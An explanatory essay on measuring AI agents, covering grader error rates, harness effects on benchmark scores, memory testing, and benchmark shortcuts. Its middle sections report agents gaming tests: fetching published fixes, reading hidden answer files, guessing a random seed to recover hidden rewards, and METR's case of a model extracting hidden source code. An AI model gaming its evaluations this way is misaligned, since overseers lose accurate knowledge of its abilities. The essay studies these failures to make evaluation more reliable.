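Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly exaggerate a rare problem. Suppose 5% of refund runs contain a real violation, and a judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the clean runs. It will flag 14% of all runs, and only about a third of the flags will be correct. If $f$ is the share of runs flagged, $a$ the share of real violations caught and $b$ the share of clean runs wrongly flagged, the true rate $v$ is

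$$v = \frac{f - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The airline can estimate $b$ from runs its staff have read and found clean. It can estimate $a$ by planting violations in good runs, for instance by deleting the identity check or changing a refund from 120 euros to 210. Planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimate of $a$ could be too high. For rules about payment, the airline would do better to check them with a program where it can and have a person read every run that the judge flags.

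## How do tools change what a score measures?

A drafting assistant needs little software around the model, while a refund agent depends on that software, called the harness. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness determines what to drop. If it drops the fare conditions before the payment step, the agent may pay a refund it would otherwise have refused. Even with a perfect grader, an evaluator could mistake this fault in the harness for a weakness in the model.

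*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records and other evidence, and concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves.

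ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same, but the harnesses differed in what the model kept from one action to the next.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation when it grows too long.

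OpenAI had already shown how much these features matter, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also discarded the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each move. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

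ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (US dollars) | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49,791 | 96.7% | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38,166 | 98.0% | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
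| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the effort level is the same for both harnesses, the gap between them ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter.

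### What each score supports

The 62.7% score is useful for comparing models that all work through the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% score is evidence of how well Astra plays these games with the context management its developer built for it.

Mixing scores from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points rather than 92.

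Using the same harness for every model suits some models better than others. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, performance probably falls more for a model trained to build on that reasoning than for one trained to keep good notes. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings in its own products, which favours OpenAI but also matches how most of its customers use the models. An airline choosing a refund agent should test models in the harness it will deploy, while the Standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how models perform with minimal help. ARC Prize will report both kinds of score on its leaderboard.

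ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built separate programs for finding a route, fighting guards and predicting patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It doesn't claim that any of the scores show artificial general intelligence, since the games are deterministic and narrow.

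### Several harnesses, with reruns as a control

A score gap between two harnesses means little if repeated runs of the same harness differ by as much. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models through three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026). Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products that have tools for searching and editing files and automatically shorten a long history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and does not manage context.

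On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the harnesses Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Some combinations did show real effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 34 of its attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, a gain just short of statistical significance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, with two runs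 each, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

A single run can also suggest an effect that isn't there. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, no difference between harnesses was significant.

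Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan under Claude Code and 1.36 under OpenCode, yet Claude Code had no detectable gain in passes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. The lighter harness doesn't always use fewer tokens overall, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

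These effects are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3, possibly because a coding agent can reread the files it has edited, while an agent that loses its reasoning during a game has to work out the rules again. Liu and Han tested mainly software repair, so their result may not extend to tasks that leave the agent less to reread.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) covered a wider range of work, with seven harnesses, ten models and 274 general tasks. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 with OpenCode to 25.9 with Goose. No harness was best for every model.

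Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. Liu and Han cite research in which scores from repeated runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst scores among seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points on average. A 5-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a harness effect, but noise can't explain a gap of 39 points.

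### Does the harness matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% under that harness to 55.4% under Claude Code.

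By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that scores on many benchmarks varied more between models than between harnesses. The highest- and lowest-scoring of eight models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the highest- and lowest-scoring of four harnesses.

Part of the disagreement comes from which models each side compared. Adding one weak model widens the range of ability, while Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability. The Harbor analysis also estimates a single effect for each harness across all models. If a harness helps one model and hurts another, as OpenCode did, the two effects can cancel out.

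To separate these effects, evaluators can run every model under every harness and split the variance of the scores $B$ into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = V_M + V_H + V_{MH}$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance between the models' average scores, $V_H$ is the variance between the harnesses' average scores, and $V_{MH}$ is the interaction, or how much the effect of a harness depends on the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds a fourth term for variation between repeated runs, which would otherwise be counted as interaction.

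Zhang and colleagues state their claim in two ways that can conflict. The first is that the harness and interaction variances together exceed the model variance, so $V_H + V_{MH} > V_M$. The second is that the claim fails if changing the model under a fixed harness moves scores more than changing the harness under a fixed model. The average variances from those two changes are $V_M + V_{MH}$ and $V_H + V_{MH}$. Both include $V_{MH}$, so the second version depends only on whether $V_M$ is larger than $V_H$. With $V_M = 4$, $V_H = 1$ and $V_{MH} = 4$, the claim is true by the first version (5 against 4) and false by the second (8 against 5).

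Whichever description is right, their practical advice is that evaluators comparing models should either use one named harness for all of them or test every combination of model and harness. A ranking from a single harness holds only for that harness.

### What to hold fixed or report

The name of a harness isn't enough to reproduce a score, because its settings also matter.

| Setting | How it can change the score |
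|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning effort | Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Tools | An agent that can run code can calculate or search where another has to reason |
| Permissions and network access | An agent with web access may find published answers |
| Context management | With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of room in 11 of 45 attempts |
| Time limit | In one of Liu and Han's runs, nine OpenCode attempts stopped after 96 minutes, where Claude Code had up to ten hours |
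| Token and step limits | A response that reaches its limit may end the attempt |
| Money | A spending cap can end long attempts, and equal scores can hide a threefold difference in cost |
| Retries | Extra attempts raise the chance of one success, and automatic retries can hide faulty tools |
| Infrastructure faults | Counting a server crash as a failure lowers the score, and leaving it out changes the number of tasks |

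Equal limits don't always make a fair comparison. If two harnesses have the same token budget but one sends 16,000 more tokens with every step, the agent in that harness gets fewer steps. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the harnesses at equal cost, equal time or equal steps, and report which they chose.

Liu and Han exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults but count attempts that hit a limit as they would any other. Excluding faults is reasonable when they have nothing to do with the agent, but if the agent filled the disk and crashed the machine, excluding the attempt would make the agent look better than it is. El Filali and Bedar add that a failure can also come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, so evaluators need to read failed runs before blaming the model.

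### Routes to a score that bypass the ability

In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access, because a downloaded repair can pass the tests without showing that the agent can repair software.

The harness can also supply answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official harnesses showed the agent some worked examples that overlapped with the airline test tasks.

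Protocol validity fails when a shortcut like this can earn the score. Shao and colleagues write the four parts of an evaluation protocol as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$$

In the refund test, the environment $E$ is the copy of the airline's systems. The information $I$ includes the passenger's message, the fare conditions and anything else the agent can read. The scoring rule $S$ compares the final records with the correct ones. The verification $V$ is the evidence that the agent earned its credit properly, such as a log entry for its fare lookup.

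Shao and colleagues describe three steps that lead to an invalid score: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads readers about the agent's ability. In the earlier example of a readable file that lists the expected refunds, the file doesn't inflate the score if the agent never reads it, or reads it without changing its answer. If the agent copies the refunds and gets full marks, the score is misleading. A score can also mislead without any action by the agent, as when the benchmark WildClawBench gave full marks for an empty summary.

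The researchers sort shortcuts by where they enter the protocol:

- *Answer source:* the solution is public. One agent searched a project's public history for the repair and copied it.
- *Hidden state:* the agent can read test files or labels that it shouldn't see.
- *Generation mechanism:* the program that creates the tasks follows a pattern. In a task about finding causes from data, the program always listed causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.
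- *Interaction feedback:* the grader's responses reveal the target. On the benchmark EdgeBench, an agent reconstructed hidden values from error reports over more than 400 submissions.
- *Evaluation pipeline:* the scoring has a loophole. One speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its measurement, so the agent stored the answers and the test timed a look-up.

To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, they subtract the score on the same task without it:

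$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

They found five cases with a usable comparison.

| Case | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty summary | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench: a loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench: hidden values reconstructed from feedback | 0.835 |
| Finding causes from the order of the variables | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: answers copied from the source papers | 0.447 |

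These gaps show how badly a score can mislead, but they don't measure average inflation. Shao and colleagues could calculate them only where they had a comparison, and they designed the cause-finding test to demonstrate the problem. For Frontier Science, runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. Other differences between the two groups of runs may explain part of that gap.

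Shao and colleagues also used an audit method called HackDetect to examine 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. It flagged problems in 431 of them (18%). Of those, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where the rate among passing runs was 67.0%. Five of the other groups contained runs that the researchers had picked because they looked suspicious, so the rates for those groups don't describe whole benchmarks.

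The second-highest rate, 66.7% on AutoLab, instead measures how many tasks exposed a shortcut (24 of 36). In several of these tasks, including one where the expected results were in a readable file, the agent ignored the shortcut and did the work.

### The sorting network

In one AutoLab task that shows all three steps, the agent had to find a sorting network for 16 inputs that used as few comparators as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order.

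Checking an answer is easy, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 values. The task can therefore have perfect outcome validity without measuring the ability to search for a network.

The task's data pointed to a known 60-comparator network whose design is public. The agent submitted that network, and its trajectory shows no search of its own, but the benchmark gave it full marks and counted the result as success at searching. Shao and colleagues would instead set a problem with no public solution and withhold the best known answer. They report no gap $G$ for this case, so it is unknown how well the agent would have done without the shortcut.

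### When is looking up an answer legitimate?

An engineer who needs a 16-input sorting network should use the published one, because devising a new one would waste time. An agent that does the same arguably does the job well. The task is a valid test of whether an agent can supply a good network, but not of whether it can discover one. Shao and colleagues accept that searching, reading files and storing results are ordinary actions, and that whether they are acceptable depends on what the benchmark claims to measure.

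A useful way to judge a shortcut is to ask whether it would also be available in the work the score is supposed to predict. A refund agent should look up the fare conditions, because it will have them when it works for the airline, but a file of expected refunds exists only in the test. The same applies to the downloaded repairs. If a library's developers have already fixed a fault, a programmer should install their version, but nobody has published a repair for a fault in the airline's own booking system.

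Before a test, evaluators should state what the score is meant to show and which sources the system may use. If they decide what it shows afterwards, they can count almost any shortcut as a skill.

### How far to trust an audit by a language model

Shao and colleagues used a language model to decide which runs were misleading, but not to calculate $G$. HackDetect first filters each run for possible evidence. The model then judges, one piece of evidence at a time, whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. It must cite exact lines and files, and later checks compare its verdict with the run's records.

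This makes each verdict easy to check, but the verdict can still be wrong. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge flagged 29 of the 38 that copied a source (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 with genuine reasoning, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct (94%).

As with the judge of refund runs, that share depends on how common the problem is. It would fall to about one in five if only 5% of runs involved copying. The false-flag rate is also very uncertain, since 2 out of 12 is compatible with anything from about 2% to 48%. The judge did better on a different benchmark, where it matched all 21 human labels, including those for runs in which the agent read a hidden file without using it.

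In the remaining three Frontier Science runs, the model gave answers it had memorised. Such answers are outside the audit's scope, and they are hard to detect because recalling an answer leaves no search or opened file in the record. The judge can also miss evidence that the initial filter didn't select, so people need to read some unflagged runs too.

GPT-5.5 was the default judge and also produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science runs, so it may have been lenient with its own work. The small difference between the reported rates, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6, gives little sign of such a bias but can't rule it out.

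### How the treatment of cheating moved one result from 11 to over 270 hours

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

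| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because evaluators can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

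The choice also affects the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Counting cheating as failure suits an airline that wants to know how often an agent does its work properly. But it probably underestimates what the model could do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get the score by any means, including cheating.

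METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks, which would supply the missing $S_{\text{intended}}$. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate reflects both the model and the harness.

METR discloses that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

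### Should a test environment stay the same or change?

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist advises evaluators to freeze the environment, which keeps scores comparable. But an agent or its developer can learn the details of that one frozen copy. Shao and colleagues recommend fresh, secret inputs for every measured run. The airline's real fares, dates and web pages also change, so a test that never varies provides little evidence of how well the agent will handle those changes.

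One compromise is to vary the test cases using recorded seeds. A seed is a number from which a program generates a repeatable series of random choices. One seed might produce a passenger with a flexible ticket who is due to fly in 30 hours, and a payment service that times out on the second call. Anyone with the same program and seed can recreate that case. Evaluators can also test two agents on the same 200 seeds, so that neither gets an easier set of cases.

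A test's random seed has to stay secret until the test is over. In one test that Shao and colleagues describe, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, and the environment used a guessable seed. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, then worked out the hidden rewards and chose the best option every time. Its score rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. A random 128-bit seed has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, far too many to search. If evaluators publish a seed so that others can repeat the test, they need new seeds for later agents.

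Removing the seed doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can then keep trying until it gets lucky. On EdgeBench's version of the computer game NetHack, an agent removed the seed and benefited from its best results over 311 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one in 311 attempts would be about 96%. Evaluators therefore have to limit the number of attempts or average over all of them.

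Two agents may also face different conditions even when they share a seed. If the program draws its next random number whenever an agent calls a tool, one extra look-up shifts the random numbers used for all later calls. The evaluator can avoid this by tying each random choice to a particular event, such as the second payment call for a given booking.

Seeded variation can only produce changes that somebody built into the program. It can generate new dates, fares and timeouts, but not a redesigned booking page that nobody expected. Recordings of real websites have a similar limit, since they contain no responses to requests that nobody made during the recording. Seeded variation can make a varied test reproducible, so an airline could use it to compare versions of its agent. It could also run a smaller test on current systems, with payments disabled, to find changes the program doesn't cover.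 The airline should report the date of that second test, because nobody will be able to repeat it exactly.

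## How should a system that remembers be tested?

When a refund agent has persistent memory, its result today depends partly on what it saved last week. A test that empties the memory before every run doesn't measure this effect. If the evaluator keeps the memory between runs, several assumptions behind the usual scores are no longer true.

### What an agent sees, tracks and keeps

A model's context window is the text currently available to it. For the refund agent, this includes its instructions, the passenger's message and the fare conditions it has just read. A task record lists which steps of the current job are done, blocked or cancelled, for example "seat cancelled, refund not yet paid". Persistent memory remains after the job ends and might include a note that this passenger prefers replies in Portuguese.

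*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, argues that "memory" is too narrow a word for what these agents store. A remembered fact is evidence the agent can weigh against other evidence. Other stored items can make the agent act or allow it to act, and a recall test reveals little about whether the agent handles those items correctly.

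| Stored item | Refund example | What a test has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The airline refunded this passenger in March | Whether the agent recalls it and notices if it is out of date |
| Preference | The passenger likes vouchers | Whether the agent stops applying it once the passenger retracts it |
| Commitment | The agent promised an answer by Friday | Whether the agent keeps the promise once, and drops it if the passenger withdraws |
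| Trigger | Refund the fare if the airline cancels the flight | Whether the agent acts on that condition and no other |
| Permission | A supervisor approved up to 500 euros for one case | Whether the agent uses it for another case or after it expires |
| Credential | An access key for the payment service | Whether the agent can still pay after the airline withdraws access |

### Earlier tasks change later scores

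Memory makes the runs of a test depend on one another. Suppose an agent fails a task once, saves the solution and then succeeds nine times. The unbiased estimator of pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row, gives $\binom{9}{5}/\binom{10}{5} = 126/252$, or 50%. That figure is wrong both for a new copy of the agent, whose chance is zero because it would fail its first run, and for the experienced agent, whose chance is 100%.

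If a system saves a wrong note while handling the fifth refund request in a sequence of 200, that note can cause errors in dozens of later requests, so the 200 results aren't independent. Evaluators should run several sequences and treat each as a single observation when they calculate uncertainty.

The order of the tasks also matters. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a system with memory correctly predicted the next step 38.0% of the time on a set of household tasks when similar tasks were grouped together, and 42.4% when the researchers shuffled them. Without memory, accuracy on five of the six benchmarks changed by less than one point between orders. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) reports that order can affect completed tasks as well. With two methods of building a memory, scores on the same programming problems varied with the order of the earlier tasks.

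*RoutePrism* (2026) traces how the order in which records arrive changes which ones the memory later supplies to the model. Evaluators can't tell why answers differ by looking at the answers alone, so they also need to log what the memory returned at each step.

Information from one item can also reveal the answer to another. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) repeated its tasks over several rounds. Agents that shared memories across users passed 82.3% of attempts, compared with 70.5% without memory, but in one experiment only 52 of 944 attempts in the second and third rounds were at tasks that nobody had tried before. The gain is therefore good evidence that memory helps with familiar tasks, but weak evidence about new ones. An airline that gets the same requests every week may care most about familiar tasks, but it should report results for familiar and new tasks separately.

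Memory can't help if the tasks in a test have too little in common. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a search of 277,594 pairs, each made up of a task and a stored memory. A word filter followed by a model judge found only 42 pairs in which the memory was relevant to the task. A test built from randomly chosen tasks could therefore make a useful memory look worthless.

### One passenger, two refunds and a new policy

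In March, Ms Silva cancels a flight because she is ill. The airline's policy is to refund medical cancellations to the card, so the agent pays her 300 euros. It saves one note that she prefers Portuguese and another that medical cancellations get a card refund. On 1 April the airline changes its policy, and tickets bought from that day on get a voucher instead. In May Ms Silva falls ill again and cancels a flight she booked on 10 April.

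The correct result is a voucher and an explanation in Portuguese. The note about language helps the agent, while the note about refunds could lead it to pay 300 euros that the airline doesn't owe. An agent with an empty memory would have to look up the policy. It might then get the payment right but reply in English. The evaluator should therefore grade the payment and the message separately.

Ignoring old notes isn't a safe rule either. If Ms Silva had bought the second ticket in March, the old policy would still apply and the note would be correct, so a good test includes both purchase dates.

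The agent must also have some way to find the new policy, or its failure won't be a failure of memory. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, calculate the limit for an extreme case, in which the relevant values change at random after every step. If a task has $N$ decisions with $b$ options each, and the agent can see the current values at only $v$ of them, then without retries

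$$P(\text{success}) \leq b^{-(N-v)}$$

If an agent must make eight decisions with four options each, and gets only one look at the start, it can succeed at most once in 16,384 attempts on average, however good its memory is.

### Memory kept, erased and replaced

To separate these effects, an evaluator can run the same sequence of requests under three conditions: with the agent's memory intact, with it cleared before every request, and with it replaced by irrelevant text of the same length. The model, harness, tools and random seeds stay the same.

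The airline's own records also stay in place. In the erased condition, the agent loses only its notes and can still find Ms Silva's March refund in the booking system. The tester therefore has to reset the environment between sequences rather than between requests.

If $S$ is the average score under each condition, the benefit of memory is

$$B = S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{erased}}$$

The irrelevant text splits this benefit into two parts:

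$$B = (S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{irrelevant}}) + (S_{\text{irrelevant}} - S_{\text{erased}})$$

Comparing kept memory with irrelevant memory shows the effect of what the notes contain. Comparing irrelevant memory with erased memory shows the effect of adding any text at all, since extra text could distract the model.

The evaluator repeats all three conditions with the requests in several orders and reports how much $B$ varies. Ms Silva's March request must still come before her May request, with the policy change in between, but the evaluator can shuffle other passengers' requests around them.

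Here is an invented result for returning passengers, half of whom come back after a change of policy that affects them:

| Second request | Kept | Erased | Irrelevant | Benefit $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 94% | 82% | 80% | +12 points |
| New policy | 70% | 82% | 80% | −12 points |
| All | 82% | 82% | 80% | 0 |

Memory helps half of the passengers and harms the other half, so the overall benefit is zero. An airline with these results should keep the memory and fix how its agent handles policy changes.

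The agent may also make different mistakes in March under each condition, so that the bookings differ by May. *Who Remembers What?* avoids this by running the first round once and replaying it for every condition. A replay isolates the effect of memory on the later request, but the airline also needs complete runs to see whether errors build up.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies a similar design within single long tasks. The researchers copied runs at the point where the harness cleared the earlier context, then kept the agent's saved notes, blanked them, or swapped them for notes from another task. Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. The models had been trained to keep such notes, so other agents may depend on theirs less.

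Irrelevant text has had little effect so far. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three models a passage about dumplings, a sleeping cat and library hours before each coding task. Success fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The passage's length did not match that of the real memories, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of longer text.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether an irrelevant memory, about houseplants, changed which news outlets models cited. On average across six models, it made no detectable difference. With the memory, however, Anthropic's Fable included right-leaning outlets 20 points more often, although that figure isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons. An evaluator should therefore test irrelevant memories on the model the airline will use, rather than rely on an average.

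Some differences in outcome are only noise. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested robot agents that had to remember a colour. Replacing the stored memory with one of a different colour changed 14.2% of outcomes, but a negligible numerical change to the memory changed 11.9%. Without that control, the 14.2% might have looked like proof that the robots were using the remembered colour. For the refund agent, repeated runs with an unchanged memory serve the same purpose.

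### Benchmarks that require action

Older memory benchmarks mostly consist of questions about past conversations. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 701 tasks whose parts depend on one another. An agent might buy a television in one session and later have to choose a stand that fits it, without being told the size again. The tasks cover shopping, group travel, web search, and mathematics and physics.

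Systems that score almost perfectly on recall did poorly here. Across 13 combinations of models and memory systems, average success ranged from 9% to 20%, and success on the travel tasks rounded to zero for every combination. One small OpenAI model that could see its full history completed 58% of the individual purchases but only 1% of the whole shopping tasks.

These averages give each of five groups of tasks equal weight, although there are 270 travel tasks and only 20 physics tasks. Weighting every task equally would lower the best result from 20% to about 11%.

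Adding a memory system didn't reliably help. The same OpenAI model averaged 16% with its full history, 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems, and 17% to 20% with tools that search the stored text. The exception was web search, where histories are very long and a simple keyword search over past sessions raised success from 6% to 28%.

The main comparison has no condition with memory erased, so it can't show the benefit $B$. Some tasks, such as filling a 30-slot itinerary or proving a result from a research paper, would be hard even with perfect memory. Success fell in later sessions, but later web-search sessions also add constraints, so forgetting may not be the only cause. The study is stronger evidence that good recall scores don't predict success at linked tasks than that poor memory causes the agents' failures.

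### Showing the task record, or enforcing it

An agent can have an accurate record of a task in view and still act against it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested language models on simulated purchasing projects. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one step and mentioned finished steps again. An agent passed only if it carried out every step that was due, repeated a step only when told to, and did nothing else.

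The researchers varied how the task record reached the model. Some runs supplied only the transcript, and others added an accurate checklist. In a third version, software showed the model at each turn what the record implied, such as "already done". The strongest version also blocked any action that contradicted the record.

| What the model gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
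|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and blocking | 98% | 95% | 98% |

All these results come from language models, and each figure is based on 128 projects. But a scripted controller that has no memory and attempts every request scored 99% with blocking. The 98% therefore shows that the software's record was accurate, not that the model remembered anything.

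Searching past messages was a poor substitute for a task record. When the larger model had only the project brief, its last two exchanges and a few retrieved memories, it passed at most 2% of projects. It failed mostly because it left steps out.

Blocking also helped on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where it raised the larger model's success from 39% to 54%. The smaller model rarely attempted forbidden changes, and its score stayed the same. Blocking works less well when the software misinterprets the request. After another model reworded the users' messages, success with blocking fell from 100% to 78% on the same projects. Zhang and colleagues used scripted users and did not test memory across sessions, so their results apply only to the task record.

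Anand and colleagues studied a related question, mostly with scripted controllers (short programs with fixed limits) instead of language models. A controller that could store two values completed every workflow when the environment repeated the current values after each step. Without the repeats, it completed about 51% of workflows, and about 1% when it had eight values to track. The controller's design guarantees a pattern like this, so it isn't a finding about AI agents, but it shows how a test can fail to measure memory. If every tool reply includes the passenger's history and the current policy, an agent that remembers nothing can get a perfect score.

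The experiments with language models were too small to be conclusive. GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 workflows, and a very small model with half a billion parameters completed none of 256.

### Outdated facts, leaks, deletion and interruption

A single score for the benefit of memory can hide serious failures, so evaluators should measure four of them separately.

*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with old, shows that a model can recognise a memory as outdated and still not act on the new fact. Models were also easily misled by requests that assumed the old fact, as when Ms Silva asks for her money "back on the card, as usual". Overwriting old notes helps only if the system can tell that two differently worded notes concern the same fact, which *StaleBench* (2026) measures directly.

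A grader should count an outdated fact as an error only if the answer treats it as current, which is the scoring rule in *PACMI* (2026). Under this rule, the agent can write that it refunded the card in March but that the policy has since changed. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) also examines the agent's steps, checking whether a misleading memory changes its action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent recovers. An agent that starts to prepare a card refund but stops after reading the new policy has recovered, though the final records wouldn't show this.

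To test for leaks between users, an evaluator can store an invented detail in one passenger's session, then send requests as another passenger and search the agent's messages and tool calls for that detail. A leak can also affect the agent's actions without appearing in any text, for example if the agent gives one passenger a voucher because another prefers vouchers. Notes that an attacker plants in memory need separate tests.

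Ding and colleagues warn that deleting a note may leave its content in summaries, search indexes and other copies. After a requested deletion, the evaluator should inspect all of these and also send a request on which the deleted fact would change the result. The agent should then behave like one that never had the fact. Both checks are needed because the agent may behave correctly only because it didn't retrieve a surviving copy. Logs that nobody can alter are useful for investigating errors but conflict with deletion, so the airline has to decide beforehand which records it will keep.

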